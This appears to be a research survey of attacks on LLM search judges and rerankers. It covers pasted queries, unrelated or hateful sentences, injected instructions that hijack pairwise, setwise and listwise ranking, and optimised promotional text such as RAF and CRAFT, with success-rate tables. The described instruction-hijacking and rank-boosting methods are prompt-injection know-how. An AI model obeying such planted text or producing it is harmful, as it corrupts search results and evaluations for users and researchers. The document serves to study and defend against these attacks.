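Some models gave higher grades for the shared words alone. Gemma graded the list of shared words about as highly as the real answer, while Qwen mostly graded it 0. Gemma also gave most passages the top grade when they began with the bare query. Mistral and Qwen remained relatively robust.

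For Gemma, then, repeating the question worked better than answering it. Yu and colleagues conclude that a full query can override a model's judgment of meaning "in most cases", which is hard to reconcile with two of the four models being relatively robust. Their results fit better with a weakness that varies widely between models of similar size. They also warn that the models may have seen the public TREC labels during training. This would probably inflate ordinary agreement with those labels, but it could not explain the grades for newly written insertions.

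### Query phrases in eight languages

Vo and colleagues tested two larger open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, in July 2026. They inserted either a query phrase or an instruction to the judge into passages from the 2022 TREC track, in eight languages. A false positive is a relevance label higher than the human one. The table gives false-positive rates as percentages.

| Language of the inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B, query phrase | Qwen3-32B, query phrase | GPT-OSS-20B, instruction | Qwen3-32B, instruction |
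|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 22 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| English | 27 | 38 | 69 | 54 |
| Arabic | 28 | 35 | 25 | 50 |
| Hebrew | 27 | 34 | 28 | 51 |
| Irish | 25 | 31 | 21 | 31 |
| Russian | 30 | 35 | 38 | 62 |
| Swahili | 26 | 30 | 18 | 35 |
| Thai | 30 | 35 | 22 | 43 |
| Vietnamese | 31 | 36 | 28 | 54 |

Inserting a query phrase raised the false positive rate modestly, by 3 to 9 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 4 to 12 for Qwen3, although Vo and colleagues describe query injection as "highly effective". Both judges overrated more than a fifth of the passages with nothing inserted, so most of the false positives on passages with a query phrase would probably have occurred anyway.

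The size of the gain is also uncertain because the paper gives two baselines for each model. Its table has 22% for GPT-OSS and 26% for Qwen3, while its text has 19% and 23%. With the lower figures, every gain would be three points larger. The significance test's degrees of freedom imply three models and eleven languages, but the paper describes two models and eight languages. The test also uses more than 170,000 labels, so even very small differences between languages would count as significant. Vo and colleagues call their study preliminary.

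Translated phrases worked about as well as English ones, and for GPT-OSS often slightly better. A Thai or Arabic translation shares almost no words with an English query, so literal word matching cannot explain the effect. The judges may have matched the query's meaning across languages. But Vo and colleagues do not report results for a neutral phrase of similar length, so we can't rule out that any foreign phrase would have raised the grades a little.

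Instructions had larger and less even effects. In English, an instruction more than tripled GPT-OSS's false positive rate, to 69%, but in Irish and Swahili the rate fell slightly below the table's baseline. Qwen3 was vulnerable in nearly every language. By contrast, Alaofi and colleagues found that most large models resisted a sentence claiming the top grade, although they used different wording, models and passages. Using a filter called PromptArmor, Vo and colleagues found that instructions were easier to remove than query phrases.

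### Which judges remain exposed

The clearest failures involve Gemma-3-4B and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with a minimal prompt. Several smaller or cheaper models from 2024 also did poorly, and Llama-3.1 8B failed badly in one of 20 conditions. Size alone is a poor guide to which models fail, since GPT-4 was among the most expensive models in Alaofi and colleagues' study, and Yu and colleagues found Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B relatively robust to the same kind of insertion.

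Researchers still have a financial reason to use vulnerable models. With the basic prompt, Alaofi and colleagues paid $29.49 to label their passages with GPT-4 and $2.63 with Llama 3 70B, which agreed with people about as well. The rationale prompt made GPT-4 less easily fooled but usually costs more, because the model writes an explanation for every passage.

No published study seems to have tested whether query words in irrelevant passages fool the frontier models of 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) includes injection tests on judges such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, but those judges compare or grade answers to prompts rather than assess search passages. The injected text often made them more accurate. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when a response contained a fake note to the evaluator, apparently because Haiku counted the note against the response.

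A pasted query might arouse less suspicion than a note to the evaluator. A legitimate response has no reason to contain such a note, but many legitimate web pages repeat a question word for word as a heading above the answer. A judge that marked down every passage containing the query would penalise those pages too, so it has to check whether an answer follows. GPT-4 and Gemma often got this step wrong.

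## 2025: LLM judges give top grades to answers with unrelated sentences added

On TREC's web queries, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B often gave high grades to good answers with an unrelated sentence attached, but almost never to unrelated text with a query pasted into it. When Tamber and Lin put one random sentence in front of relevant passages, GPT-4o graded 53.2% of the altered passages 3 (perfectly relevant) and 97.9% at least 2 (highly relevant). Llama gave a 3 to 22.6% and at least a 2 to 59.5%. Not all of these grades are mistakes, because the TREC scale allows an answer to come with other material.

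### What the two judges accepted

As in the tests of retrievers and rerankers, the relevant passages were either each model's top choice or texts written by GPT-4o. The table gives S@3 / S@2+ as percentages.

| Passage and added text | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Real passage, one sentence at the start | 53.2 / 97.9 | 22.6 / 59.5 |
| Real passage, one sentence in the middle | 31.7 / 94.6 | 25.1 / 70.8 |
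| Real passage, one sentence at the end | 30.6 / 96.1 | 17.6 / 59.8 |
| Real passage, two sentences at the start | 55.7 / 99.0 | 13.2 / 61.6 |
| Real passage, one hateful sentence at the start | 41.4 / 96.0 | 26.7 / 59.4 |
| GPT-4o passage of 50 words, one sentence at the start | 93.0 / 99.6 | 1.0 / 94.6 |
| GPT-4o passage of 100 words, one sentence at the start | 98.6 / 99.8 | 0.4 / 95.3 |
| GPT-4o passage of 200 words, one sentence at the start | 100 / 100 | 23.3 / 96.1 |

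Retrievers and rerankers were least affected by an unrelated sentence when it came at the end of a passage, but GPT-4o was least affected when it came at the start. The wording of the grading scale would suggest the opposite for GPT-4o, because grade 2 is for an answer hidden among other material, and an answer that opens the passage is less hidden than one that follows an advert. Tamber and Lin find the pattern hard to explain. One untested possibility is that the prompt puts the grading question directly after the passage, so an unrelated sentence at the end is the last thing the model processes before the question.

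Adding a second foreign sentence at the start did not lower GPT-4o's grades. S@3 rose from 53.2% to 55.7%, but with 485 passages that could be chance. A second sentence in the middle or at the end probably did lower them. Tamber and Lin report GPT-4o's average S@3 across all three positions, with one and two sentences, as 34.6% on the 2019 queries and 31.5% on the 2020 queries. If that average weights every arrangement equally, the two missing from the table (two sentences in the middle and two at the end) must average only about 13%.

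An added sentence might also affect grades by making the passage longer. Yu and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, rewrite passages at different lengths without changing their meaning. Their four small judges gave the shortened versions lower grades. Lengthening raised the grades of passages that had started low but could lower those of highly relevant ones. Length therefore does little to explain Tamber and Lin's results, because they used the passages each judge had scored highest.

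### The missing grades for clean passages

Tamber and Lin do not report how the judges graded the same passages without the foreign sentence, so the table does not show how often the sentence lowered a grade. If GPT-4o had given every clean passage a 3, a sentence at the start would have lowered the grade of nearly half of them. But a judge's highest-scoring passage for a query may have had a lower grade, because the judge may not have found one that deserved a 3. If only 80% of the clean passages had a 3, and the sentence raised none of the others to a 3, about two thirds of the passages that had a 3 would have kept it.

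GPT-4o's grades for its own passages are clearer evidence. After the sentence was added, 93.0% of the 50-word passages still got a 3, so it can have lowered at most 7% of them from the top grade. A typical MS MARCO sentence has about 17 words and makes up a quarter of the altered 50-word text. The share is similar for real passages, at about 22%, so the amount of unrelated text cannot explain why GPT-4o gave real passages so many fewer top grades. Many of the real passages may have been 2s or borderline 3s before the sentence was added. GPT-4o may also favour its own writing, although Yu and colleagues cite Balog and colleagues' finding that LLM judges have no general bias towards LLM-written text, even within one model family.

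The missing grades make Llama's results on GPT-4o's passages impossible to interpret. Llama gave at least a 2 to about 95% of the altered 50-word and 100-word passages, but a 3 to 1% or fewer. It may have detected the unrelated sentence nearly every time and given a 2, as the scale specifies, or it may rarely give short GPT-4o passages a 3, even when they are unaltered. The share of 3s rose to 23.3% at 200 words, which fits both explanations.

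Tamber and Lin call GPT-4o more vulnerable than Llama to sentence injection, even though it is the stronger model. The S@3 figures for real passages support this for every arrangement in the table. A lower S@2+ figure is not clearly better, however. Llama gave a 0 or a 1 to about 40% of the real passages with a sentence added in front, and those grades are wrong for any passage that still contains an answer. Some of the passages may never have contained one, since Llama, the weaker judge, chose them.

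### Hateful sentences

When the inserted sentence was hateful, GPT-4o's S@3 fell from 53.2% to 41.4%. Part of the drop comes from the content filter in Microsoft's Azure service, through which Tamber and Lin ran the model. The filter rejected some requests, and they recorded a 0 for each. Only 4.0% of the passages in this test got less than a 2, so the filter can account for at most 4 of the roughly 12 percentage points. GPT-4o presumably gave most of the other affected passages a 2 instead of a 3, either for the hateful content or for some other difference between the two sets of sentences. Llama's S@3 was slightly higher with hateful sentences.

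The placement or amount of added text seems to matter here too. Averaged over all positions with one and two added sentences, GPT-4o gave at least a 2 to 77% to 78% of the passages with hateful text, compared with 93% to 95% of those with random text. Tamber and Lin do not say how much of that gap the filter caused. Researchers who call a model through another service, or run an open model on their own machines, may have no such filter.

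Some altered passages succeeded at every stage of a search system. Tamber and Lin gave the same GPT-4o-written passages with added sentences to BGE-large, MonoT5-large and GPT-4o. Many passages that GPT-4o graded 3 also ranked first with one or both of the other models. An attacker who doesn't know which models a search system uses could therefore test passages on several public models and publish those that succeed on all of them.

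### Which grade is right

A grade of 2 still fits best if the tyre advert comes before the answer about the egg instead of after it. The passage gives the exact answer, but 13 of its 37 words advertise tyres, so it is hardly dedicated to the query.

Tamber and Lin count an attack as successful if the model still rates the passage as relevant after the attacker adds a message to it. A judge that ignores unrelated text will give a good answer a high grade whatever someone adds to it. If developers train a ranker on those grades, it won't learn from them to rank the clean answer higher.

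One argument for the top grade is that the passage still tells the cook how long to boil the egg. NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, has long counted a document as relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use any information from it, however little (*Data - English Relevance Judgements*, 2000). This rule would accept the egg passage even if ten adverts surrounded the answer, but it is meant for yes-or-no judgments of whole documents, which normally include material on other subjects. Web pages are also full of menus, notices and adverts, so a judge that rejected every passage with a stray sentence would discard many useful answers.

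These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an attack can succeed even when the judge grades correctly. A grade of 2 for the egg passage follows the scale and also serves the tyre shop's purpose. GPT-4o's S@2+ of 97.9% would be close to ideal if all the grades were 2s.

Even S@3, the better test of error, depends on the meaning of "dedicated". One unrelated sentence makes up only about 8% of an altered 200-word passage, and a reasonable assessor might still call that passage dedicated to the query. GPT-4o's S@3 of 100% on those passages is therefore weaker evidence of error than its 93.0% on the 50-word passages.

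The correct grade can also depend on the instructions that accompany the scale. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) uses a prompt with the same four definitions, plus rules for applying them. Under one rule, a passage gets a 3 only if it is "primarily about the query, or contains vital information about the topic". The egg passage meets both conditions, so a 3 would be correct under that prompt. The basic prompt that Tamber and Lin used has no such rule, so the 3s in their experiment are harder to defend.

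The effect of position is stronger evidence against GPT-4o as a judge than any single rate. The advert takes up the same share of the passage at the start as at the end, so a judge assessing dedication should grade both versions the same. GPT-4o gave a 3 far more often when the foreign sentence came first. When Tamber and Lin pasted the query at the start of passages it had graded 2, it raised 46.0% of them to a 3 and lowered about 6%, although repeating a question does not make a passage more dedicated to it. Tamber and Lin do not report having GPT-4o regrade the unaltered passages, so some of these grades might have changed anyway. Still, GPT-4o's choice between 2 and 3 seems to depend on cues that have little to do with how the grades are defined.

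The effect of an undeserved 3 depends on the measure. TREC's binary measures treat 2 and 3 alike, so grading a passage 3 instead of 2 doesn't change the score. In nDCG, which gives a system more credit for higher grades near the top of its ranking, a 3 is usually worth one and a half times as much as a 2. Some versions of nDCG convert a grade g into 2^g − 1, which makes a 3 worth 7 and a 2 worth 3. Under those versions, a system that ranked the answer with the advert first would get more than twice the credit it deserved for that passage.

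### What human assessors might do

Tamber and Lin compared GPT-4o with human assessors on ordinary passages but did not ask people to grade the altered ones. Vo and colleagues also did not test whether injected text in several languages affects human assessors, leaving that for future work. GPT-4o's 3s for the egg passage would be clear errors if people nearly always gave it a 2, but would look like a normal reading of an ambiguous scale if people also gave it a 3 half the time.

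The indirect evidence is mixed. Farzi and Dietz review studies in which searchers judged results by accuracy, reliability and clarity as well as by topic. A person who needed the answer would therefore probably rate a page lower if it included a tyre advert, and much lower if it contained a slur. But TREC assessors grade for someone else and follow written definitions that do not mention reliability or decency.

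Human assessors can also grade generously. Farzi and Dietz show two passages retrieved for a question about whether larger lobsters become tougher when cooked. Neither discusses size, but the human assessor still gave a 2 to the one warning that overcooking makes lobster tails tough and a 1 to the one in which a chef compares the texture of different parts. An assessor who gives a 2 to a passage without a direct answer might well give a 3 to an exact answer with an unrelated sentence in front.

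Researchers might be able to settle part of the question with existing data. Tamber and Lin noticed that search collections already contain passages made of unrelated sentences, probably because software extracted them from web pages with complicated layouts. TREC assessors have graded more than 20,000 passages for the 2019 and 2020 queries, and some of those are likely to be such mixtures. Researchers could check the grades of the mixed passages that contain an exact answer, if they can find enough of them.

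### Grading each part of relevance

A single grade combines two questions, whether the passage gives the answer and how much of it is about the query. Farzi and Dietz have the LLM grade four criteria separately, each from 0 to 3:

- Exactness is how precisely the passage answers the query.
- Topicality is whether the passage is about the subject of the whole query and not just one word of it.
- Coverage is how much of the passage is dedicated to the query and related topics.
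- Contextual fit is whether the passage gives useful background.

The LLM grades each of the four criteria in a separate prompt, then assigns a final grade based on those four grades. In an alternative version, a program adds up the four grades and converts the total to a final grade of 3 (for 10 to 12), 2 (for 7 to 9), 1 (for 5 or 6) or 0 (for anything lower). Farzi and Dietz chose these thresholds to fit human judgments on a development set. *Best in Tau@LLMJudge* (2024) describes an earlier form of the method with the same criteria.

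An unrelated sentence should lower the coverage score. Suppose a judge gives the plain egg answer 3 for exactness, 3 for topicality, 3 for coverage and 1 for contextual fit, for a total of 10 and a final grade of 3. With the advert added, coverage drops to 2 and the total to 9, so the final grade is 2, the correct grade on the scale.

But the sum lets a high grade on one criterion make up for a low grade on another. If the answer also explained why the white sets before the yolk, its contextual fit might be 3 and its clean total 12. The same advert would then lower the total to 11, which still earns a final grade of 3, and coverage could even fall to 1 without changing that grade. An attacker who writes a fuller answer can therefore include more foreign text. Requiring a coverage grade of 3 for a final grade of 3 would prevent this, but Farzi and Dietz tested no combination with such a rule.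 Having the LLM combine the grades can be stricter than the sum. In an example from *Best in Tau@LLMJudge*, a passage with two 2s and two 3s, which add up to 10, gets a final grade of 2.

The method is good at ranking search systems. In the LLMJudge challenge of July 2024, which used 25 queries from the 2023 Deep Learning track, it achieved the second-highest Kendall's τ (0.948) with a model of only 8 billion parameters. Its grades for single passages were much less reliable. They matched the human grades for 39% of passages, and most of the large errors were grades that were too high. Human assessors had given a 3 to 98 of the 433 passages that the method graded 3, and a 0 to 122 of them.

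Farzi and Dietz examined system rankings, agreement with people and the role of each criterion, but they did not test manipulated passages, so their results do not show whether the coverage grade catches an inserted sentence. Leaving out coverage lowered τ from 0.871 to 0.836 on the 2020 queries and made almost no difference on the LLMJudge data (0.952 against 0.949). Vo and colleagues report that injected text raised the rate of overrating under both criteria-based prompts and UMBRELA's, but they do not give separate figures. The coverage grade may not fall much when a query phrase is added, since the phrase is about the query. Because of its extra prompts, Farzi and Dietz's method ran more than five times slower than UMBRELA with Llama-3 8B.

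Another option is to have the judge compare two passages. A clean answer should beat the same answer with an advert added, whatever grade the altered version deserves. Yu and colleagues tested their four small models on pairs of passages with different human grades, presenting each pair in both orders. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases. But models changed their choice with the order in 24% to 45% of pairs, more often when the two grades were close. An answer and its altered copy are very close, so these models would probably often fail to separate them, though larger models might do better.

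### Separate grades for quality and safety

All four of Farzi and Dietz's criteria concern relevance. A sentence about tyres and a racist sentence of the same length should lower coverage equally, although a search company would want to treat them differently. One solution is to build safety into the relevance grade, as Tamber and Lin did with a stricter prompt that tells the judge to give a 0 for harmful content unrelated to the query. But a researcher who later finds a 0 in a dataset cannot tell whether the passage was off topic or answered the question and added a slur.

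Separate grades avoid that ambiguity. The egg passage with a slur would get a 2 for relevance and fail on safety, and a search engine could remove it without training its ranker to treat boiling instructions as irrelevant to boiling eggs. An advert might lower only the quality grade. But a ranker has to put passages in a single order, so someone still has to decide how much a safety or quality problem counts against relevance. Different uses may also need different rules. A person reading search results can skip an advert, but in RAG the whole passage goes to an LLM, and the added sentence could be an instruction to it.

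Recent guidelines for LLM judges focus more on consistency than on this kind of separation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends using the same model, prompt and settings for every system in a comparison, reporting them in full, combining judges from different model families, and having people check a representative sample of the results. These precautions are sensible against ordinary bias but offer limited protection against inserted text. A representative sample contains few attack passages unless someone adds them on purpose. Combining judges would not have helped much on the short passages by GPT-4o, since GPT-4o and Llama each gave more than 94% of them a grade of at least 2.

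*NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a search dataset in Brazilian Portuguese, found that asking a judge to explain its grades made the resulting system rankings more accurate and stable but did not reduce its tendency to grade too high. It recommends testing a judge on the whole task it will be used for, not only on the labels it produces. For sentence injection, that would mean training one ranker on the judge's grades and another on human grades, then counting how often each ranks an answer with unrelated sentences above a clean one.

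## 2025 and 2026: instructions and machine-written attack text against rerankers

When a general-purpose LLM reranks passages by comparing several in one prompt, an attacker can use text in a passage to instruct the model which one to choose. In *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025), Qian, Zeng and colleagues injected such instructions into the less relevant of two passages, and Llama-3.3-70B switched to that passage in more than 99% of cases. Other researchers have used optimisation or training to produce attack text that contains no instructions and reads like ordinary prose. For CRAFT, the most thoroughly tested of these attacks, Bigdeli and colleagues trained an LLM to write one sentence that raises a passage's rank. The attack moved 22% to 57% of the lowest-ranked candidates into a reranker's top ten, depending on the queries.

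### Passages that share a prompt

A pointwise reranker processes one passage at a time, so text added to the ferry passage can change only that passage's score. Pairwise, listwise and setwise LLM rerankers receive several passages in one prompt. In setwise reranking, the model picks the most relevant passage from a small set, and a sorting program repeats this with different sets until it has a ranking. With all three types, the attacker's text shares a prompt with the ranking instructions and the competing passages, so it can affect how the model treats the plain egg answer, which the attacker cannot edit.

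Plain insertion adds signs of relevance to a passage, but the model still compares the passage with the query. An injected instruction changes the comparison itself, so it doesn't have to relate to the query. The attacker can put the same instruction in any passage without guessing what people will search for.

Qian and colleagues tested two attacks:

- Decision objective hijacking replaces the task. The injected text tells the model to stop judging relevance and do something simpler, to which the attacker's passage is the answer.
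- Decision criteria hijacking keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the attacker's passage qualifies.

The task attack has to match the form of answer the reranker expects, such as a choice between two labels, so the attacker needs some knowledge of the ranking prompt. The criteria attack does not have to match that form, so Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat. They attribute both attacks to two weaknesses in the models, which do not reliably separate a document's content from instructions and do not keep to their original criteria when a conflicting instruction appears.

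### Success against one or three rivals

The experiments used graded passages from TREC 2019 and 2020. Qian and colleagues paired a passage graded 3 with a lower-graded one, or grouped four passages with different grades, and attacked a less relevant one. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiments in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. They describe the target slightly differently, as a passage the model had not chosen when given the same set without an attack. An attack succeeded if the model chose the target or, in listwise ranking, put it first.

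The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Yin and colleagues measured on the 2019 queries with the instruction at the end of the passage. Each rate is based on up to 4,096 comparisons.

| Model | Pairwise, task | Pairwise, criteria | Setwise, task | Setwise, criteria | Listwise, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 36.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
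| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2 | 38.2 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 70.9 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | no valid output |

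Most of these rates are close to the original ones. The largest differences are for the small Qwen3 models. For example, the setwise criteria attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded in 62% of cases in the first study and 84% in the second. The table leaves out the listwise task attack because its original prompt contained an error that often produced unusable answers. Yin and colleagues corrected the prompt after consulting Qian and colleagues, but excluded the attack from their further analyses.

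Neither study reports a control with harmless text of the same length. However, the 3.3% for Qwen3-1.7B shows that a few extra lines seldom change that model's choice unless the model acts on their content.

### Which models follow the attacker

Qian and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable, and the largest models in the table have some of the highest rates. A model that follows instructions well will presumably also follow the attacker's. Yin and colleagues found that the rates rose fairly steadily with size in the Gemma 3 family but not in the Qwen3 family. With the pairwise criteria attack, Qwen3-0.6B was far easier to manipulate than the 1.7B and 8B versions, but the rate rose to 98% for the 14B version. Gemma-3-1B's low rates don't make it a good choice, because it ranks passages worse than BM25 even without an attack.

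A small test on real web pages suggests the opposite. Qian and colleagues took Google's top ten results for each of ten queries, had two Llama-3 models rank the raw pages, and attacked the page each model ranked last, which could rise at most nine places. Across eleven wordings of the ranking prompt, the average shift was 2.1 to 4.7 places with the 8B model and 0.8 to 2.3 with the 70B model. These shifts are modest compared with success rates of 99%, though ten queries is a very small sample.

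The length of web pages may be one reason. Yin and colleagues also attacked passages from four BEIR collections. The attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia, whose texts average 50 words, less often on TREC-COVID's abstracts, which average 161, and less often still on a collection of arguments averaging 292. A short instruction, like a single copy of a query, makes up a smaller share of a long text. Length doesn't explain all the differences, since SciFact's scientific abstracts were harder to attack than the longer arguments.

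The attacks seldom worked on the two Flan-T5 models, the clearest exception to the high rates, although these models rank passages about as well as several of the vulnerable ones. Flan-T5 has an encoder that processes the whole prompt in both directions before a decoder writes the answer, whereas the other models process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues think the likely cause is this design, along with Flan-T5's original training to fill in missing stretches of text, but they tested neither explanation. Flan-T5 also differs from the other models in age and instruction training, so a newer model with the same design might be less resistant.

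Resisting injected instructions also doesn't guarantee that a model resists plain insertion. Tamber and Lin pasted the query into unrelated passages and moved many of them into the top five for MonoT5 and RankT5, which belong to the same broad family of models as Flan-T5. Nobody seems to have tried this on Flan-T5.

Using only a fraction of a model's parameters for each token also made little difference. Attacks had an average success rate of 84.8% against Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 of its 30 billion parameters per token, and 83.6% against Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters.

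### Where the instruction goes

In tests by Qian and colleagues, the pairwise criteria attack on Qwen3-32B succeeded in 95% of cases with the instruction at the end of the passage and 59% with it at the start, an exception to their description of the weakness as "position-agnostic". In pairwise ranking, Yin and colleagues found a similar drop for that model and little effect of position on most others. In setwise ranking, attacks often did better by 10 to 20 percentage points with the instruction at the end.

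A pasted query, by contrast, usually works best at the start. It may affect how a model reads the rest of the passage, while an instruction at the end is closer to the point where the model has to answer. This explanation is a guess, and the many exceptions among individual models suggest that the effect of position also depends on training.

### Damage to a whole ranking

Because success in a set of four does not show how an attack affects a search results page, Yin and colleagues had setwise rerankers reorder BM25's top 100 passages, with an instruction in every passage graded 0. They measured nDCG over the first ten results, where 1 is a perfect ranking. BM25 alone scored 0.51.

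| Model | No attack | Task, end | Task, start | Criteria, end | Criteria, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Excluding Gemma-3-1B and the two Flan-T5 models, the average score of the other twelve models fell from 0.69 to 0.23. The attack made them much worse than using no reranker. Qian and colleagues had earlier reported a steeper fall for Llama-3-70B, from 0.74 to 0.07, in a similar test.

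Flan-T5-XL did slightly better with the instruction at the start of the passage than with no attack, although only the gain under the criteria attack was statistically significant. The model probably improved because only irrelevant passages contained the instruction. A reranker that treats the instruction as additional irrelevant text will move those passages down, which improves the ranking.

These figures are weak evidence of what one dishonest website could gain, because the attacker in this test knows which candidates are irrelevant and can edit all of them. Yin and colleagues admit that such conditions are often unlikely in practice. A website owner can usually edit only their own page. An instruction there might work better than in this test because no other instructions would compete with it, but neither study measured how far a single attacked passage rises in a list of a hundred.

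### Optimised text in product descriptions

Instructions are easy to recognise for anyone looking for them. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to get a similar effect without instructions by adapting the older gradient-guided attacks to LLMs that rank lists of products. Their method, RAF, extends a product description one token at a time, in two stages. The first stage uses the model's gradients to shortlist 512 tokens that should help move the product to first place while keeping the description readable. The second runs the model on each shortlisted token and weighs ranking and readability again. Readability gets more weight where the model's next-token predictions are more confident.

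Xing and colleagues tested their attack on shuffled lists of books, cameras and coffee machines, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With 30 added tokens, the target's average rank was between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and product type. They calculate that it would have been 5.5 with no attack. A version of the attack optimised only for readability is a better control. It averaged 5.8 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3.7 for the full method. Two earlier optimisation attacks often produced average ranks worse than 5.5. The original tests of those attacks had always put the target product last in the prompt, which may have inflated their results.

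The added text was also much less improbable than the text from either earlier attack in nearly every comparison. In one case, though, it promoted a book by falsely claiming that the book had won a Pulitzer Prize. A reranker that moves the book up because of that claim is arguably working correctly, but from false information, which is a different failure from responding to strange tokens.

RAF needs the model's weights, so an attack on a closed model has to reuse text prepared on an open one. Text prepared on Llama-3.1-8B worked almost as well on the three other open models. On OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1, the average rank was 5.76. Xing and colleagues describe this as partial effectiveness, but it is slightly worse than the 5.5 they expect with no attack. RAF also tended to give different products the same stock phrases, which a shop could find by searching its listings for repetition.

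### CRAFT: learning from changes in rank

CRAFT adds one sentence to the attacker's passage and leaves the rest unchanged. Bigdeli and colleagues first built a set of successful examples. They took 1,000 MS MARCO queries and used MiniLM to rerank BM25's top 1,000 passages for each. From every reranked list, they chose five easier targets, ranked between 51st and 100th, and the five lowest-ranked passages.

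Qwen3-32B then received the query, the target and the five top-ranked passages, and wrote candidate sentences. Each sentence had to contain at least five key terms from the query and the top passages, or close equivalents, but could not answer the query or contain it outright. CRAFT therefore loosely resembles keyword injection, except that an LLM turns the keywords into prose. A program inserted each sentence at several places in the target and ranked the results with MiniLM. If none reached the top ten, Qwen3-32B received the most successful attempts and wrote new ones, for up to five rounds. The best place was the very start of the passage for 64% of the targets.

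Bigdeli and colleagues kept only the clearest successes, in which an easier target had reached the top ten or a harder one the top 50. They trained two LLMs, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, to reproduce those sentences. A second round of training used pairs of sentences for the same target. The preferred sentence s⁺ was the one that took the passage highest within the top ten, and the rejected sentence s⁻ was the one that came closest without getting there. Training pushed down

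loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻) ] )

where π is the probability that the LLM gives a sentence, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With β at 1, the loss is 0.69 when the LLM finds both sentences equally likely and 0.13 when the difference in brackets is 2. The LLM therefore learns what separates a near miss from a success, using nothing from the reranker except its ordering.

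On the MS MARCO test queries, this second round raised the 70-billion-parameter version's top-ten placement rate from 26% to 45% for easier targets and from 9% to 22% for harder ones.

The table compares that version with six earlier attacks on MiniLM. Each cell gives the percentage of targets that reached the top 10, followed by the percentage that reached the top 50. Brittle-BERT and PAT add trigger words, PRADA swaps in synonyms, and IDEM and EMPRA add sentences. AttChain has an LLM rewrite the passage in steps while checking its rank.

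| Attack | MS MARCO, easier | MS MARCO, harder | TREC 2019, easier | TREC 2019, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1.2 / 25.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.6 / 39.4 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| PAT | 1.4 / 17.2 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 3.6 / 22.7 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 12.9 / 56.8 | 4.2 / 23.4 | 42.1 / 78.9 | 16.1 / 47.6 |
| IDEM | 32.1 / 84.8 | 8.3 / 34.5 | 63.9 / 92.9 | 26.2 / 54.3 |
| AttChain | 34.5 / 83.9 | 12.2 / 42.4 | 64.8 / 94.2 | 35.0 / 67.6 |
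| EMPRA | 43.5 / 93.4 | 10.7 / 40.8 | 78.7 / 97.3 | 44.2 / 74.4 |
| CRAFT | 44.5 / 95.8 | 22.2 / 70.5 | 79.5 / 98.4 | 56.9 / 84.1 |

CRAFT's advantage over EMPRA is mainly on harder targets. On easier ones, its lead in the top ten is too small to be significant. Results were similar on the 2019 and 2020 queries.

All the stronger attacks did much better on the TREC queries than on MS MARCO, probably because of how Bigdeli and colleagues divided the MS MARCO queries. Only 125 of the original 1,000 queries had produced no clear success in the first stage, and all 125 went into the test set of 200. The MS MARCO results therefore come from unusually resistant queries.

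### Transfer to other rerankers

Bigdeli and colleagues also tested the passages on models not used in training. DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA are small rerankers like MiniLM. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is an embedding model, and RankZephyr is a listwise reranker built on the LLM Mistral-7B. The table uses the same measures as the previous one.

| Model | MS MARCO, easier | MS MARCO, harder | TREC 2019, easier | TREC 2019, harder |
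|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1 / 89.6 | 23.5 / 59.9 | 72.3 / 95.0 | 52.6 / 78.0 |
| ELECTRA | 43.1 / 92.1 | 17.0 / 57.8 | 76.2 / 98.0 | 53.7 / 78.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 27.6 / 84.6 | 4.6 / 31.4 | 53.7 / 90.1 | 26.5 / 56.6 |
| RankZephyr | 19.0 / 62.2 | 5.6 / 25.5 | 41.1 / 69.6 | 23.5 / 51.6 |

CRAFT's sentences were somewhat less effective on the two rerankers similar to MiniLM. For harder MS MARCO targets, the top-50 rate fell from 70.5% on MiniLM to 59.9% on DistilRoBERTa and 57.8% on ELECTRA. The sentences lost much more of their effect on the other two models, though they still moved about a quarter of the last-placed TREC passages into RankZephyr's top ten. The rates for easier targets may overstate the effect on other models, because those targets were chosen using MiniLM and another model may already have ranked some of them in its top 50 without the added sentence.

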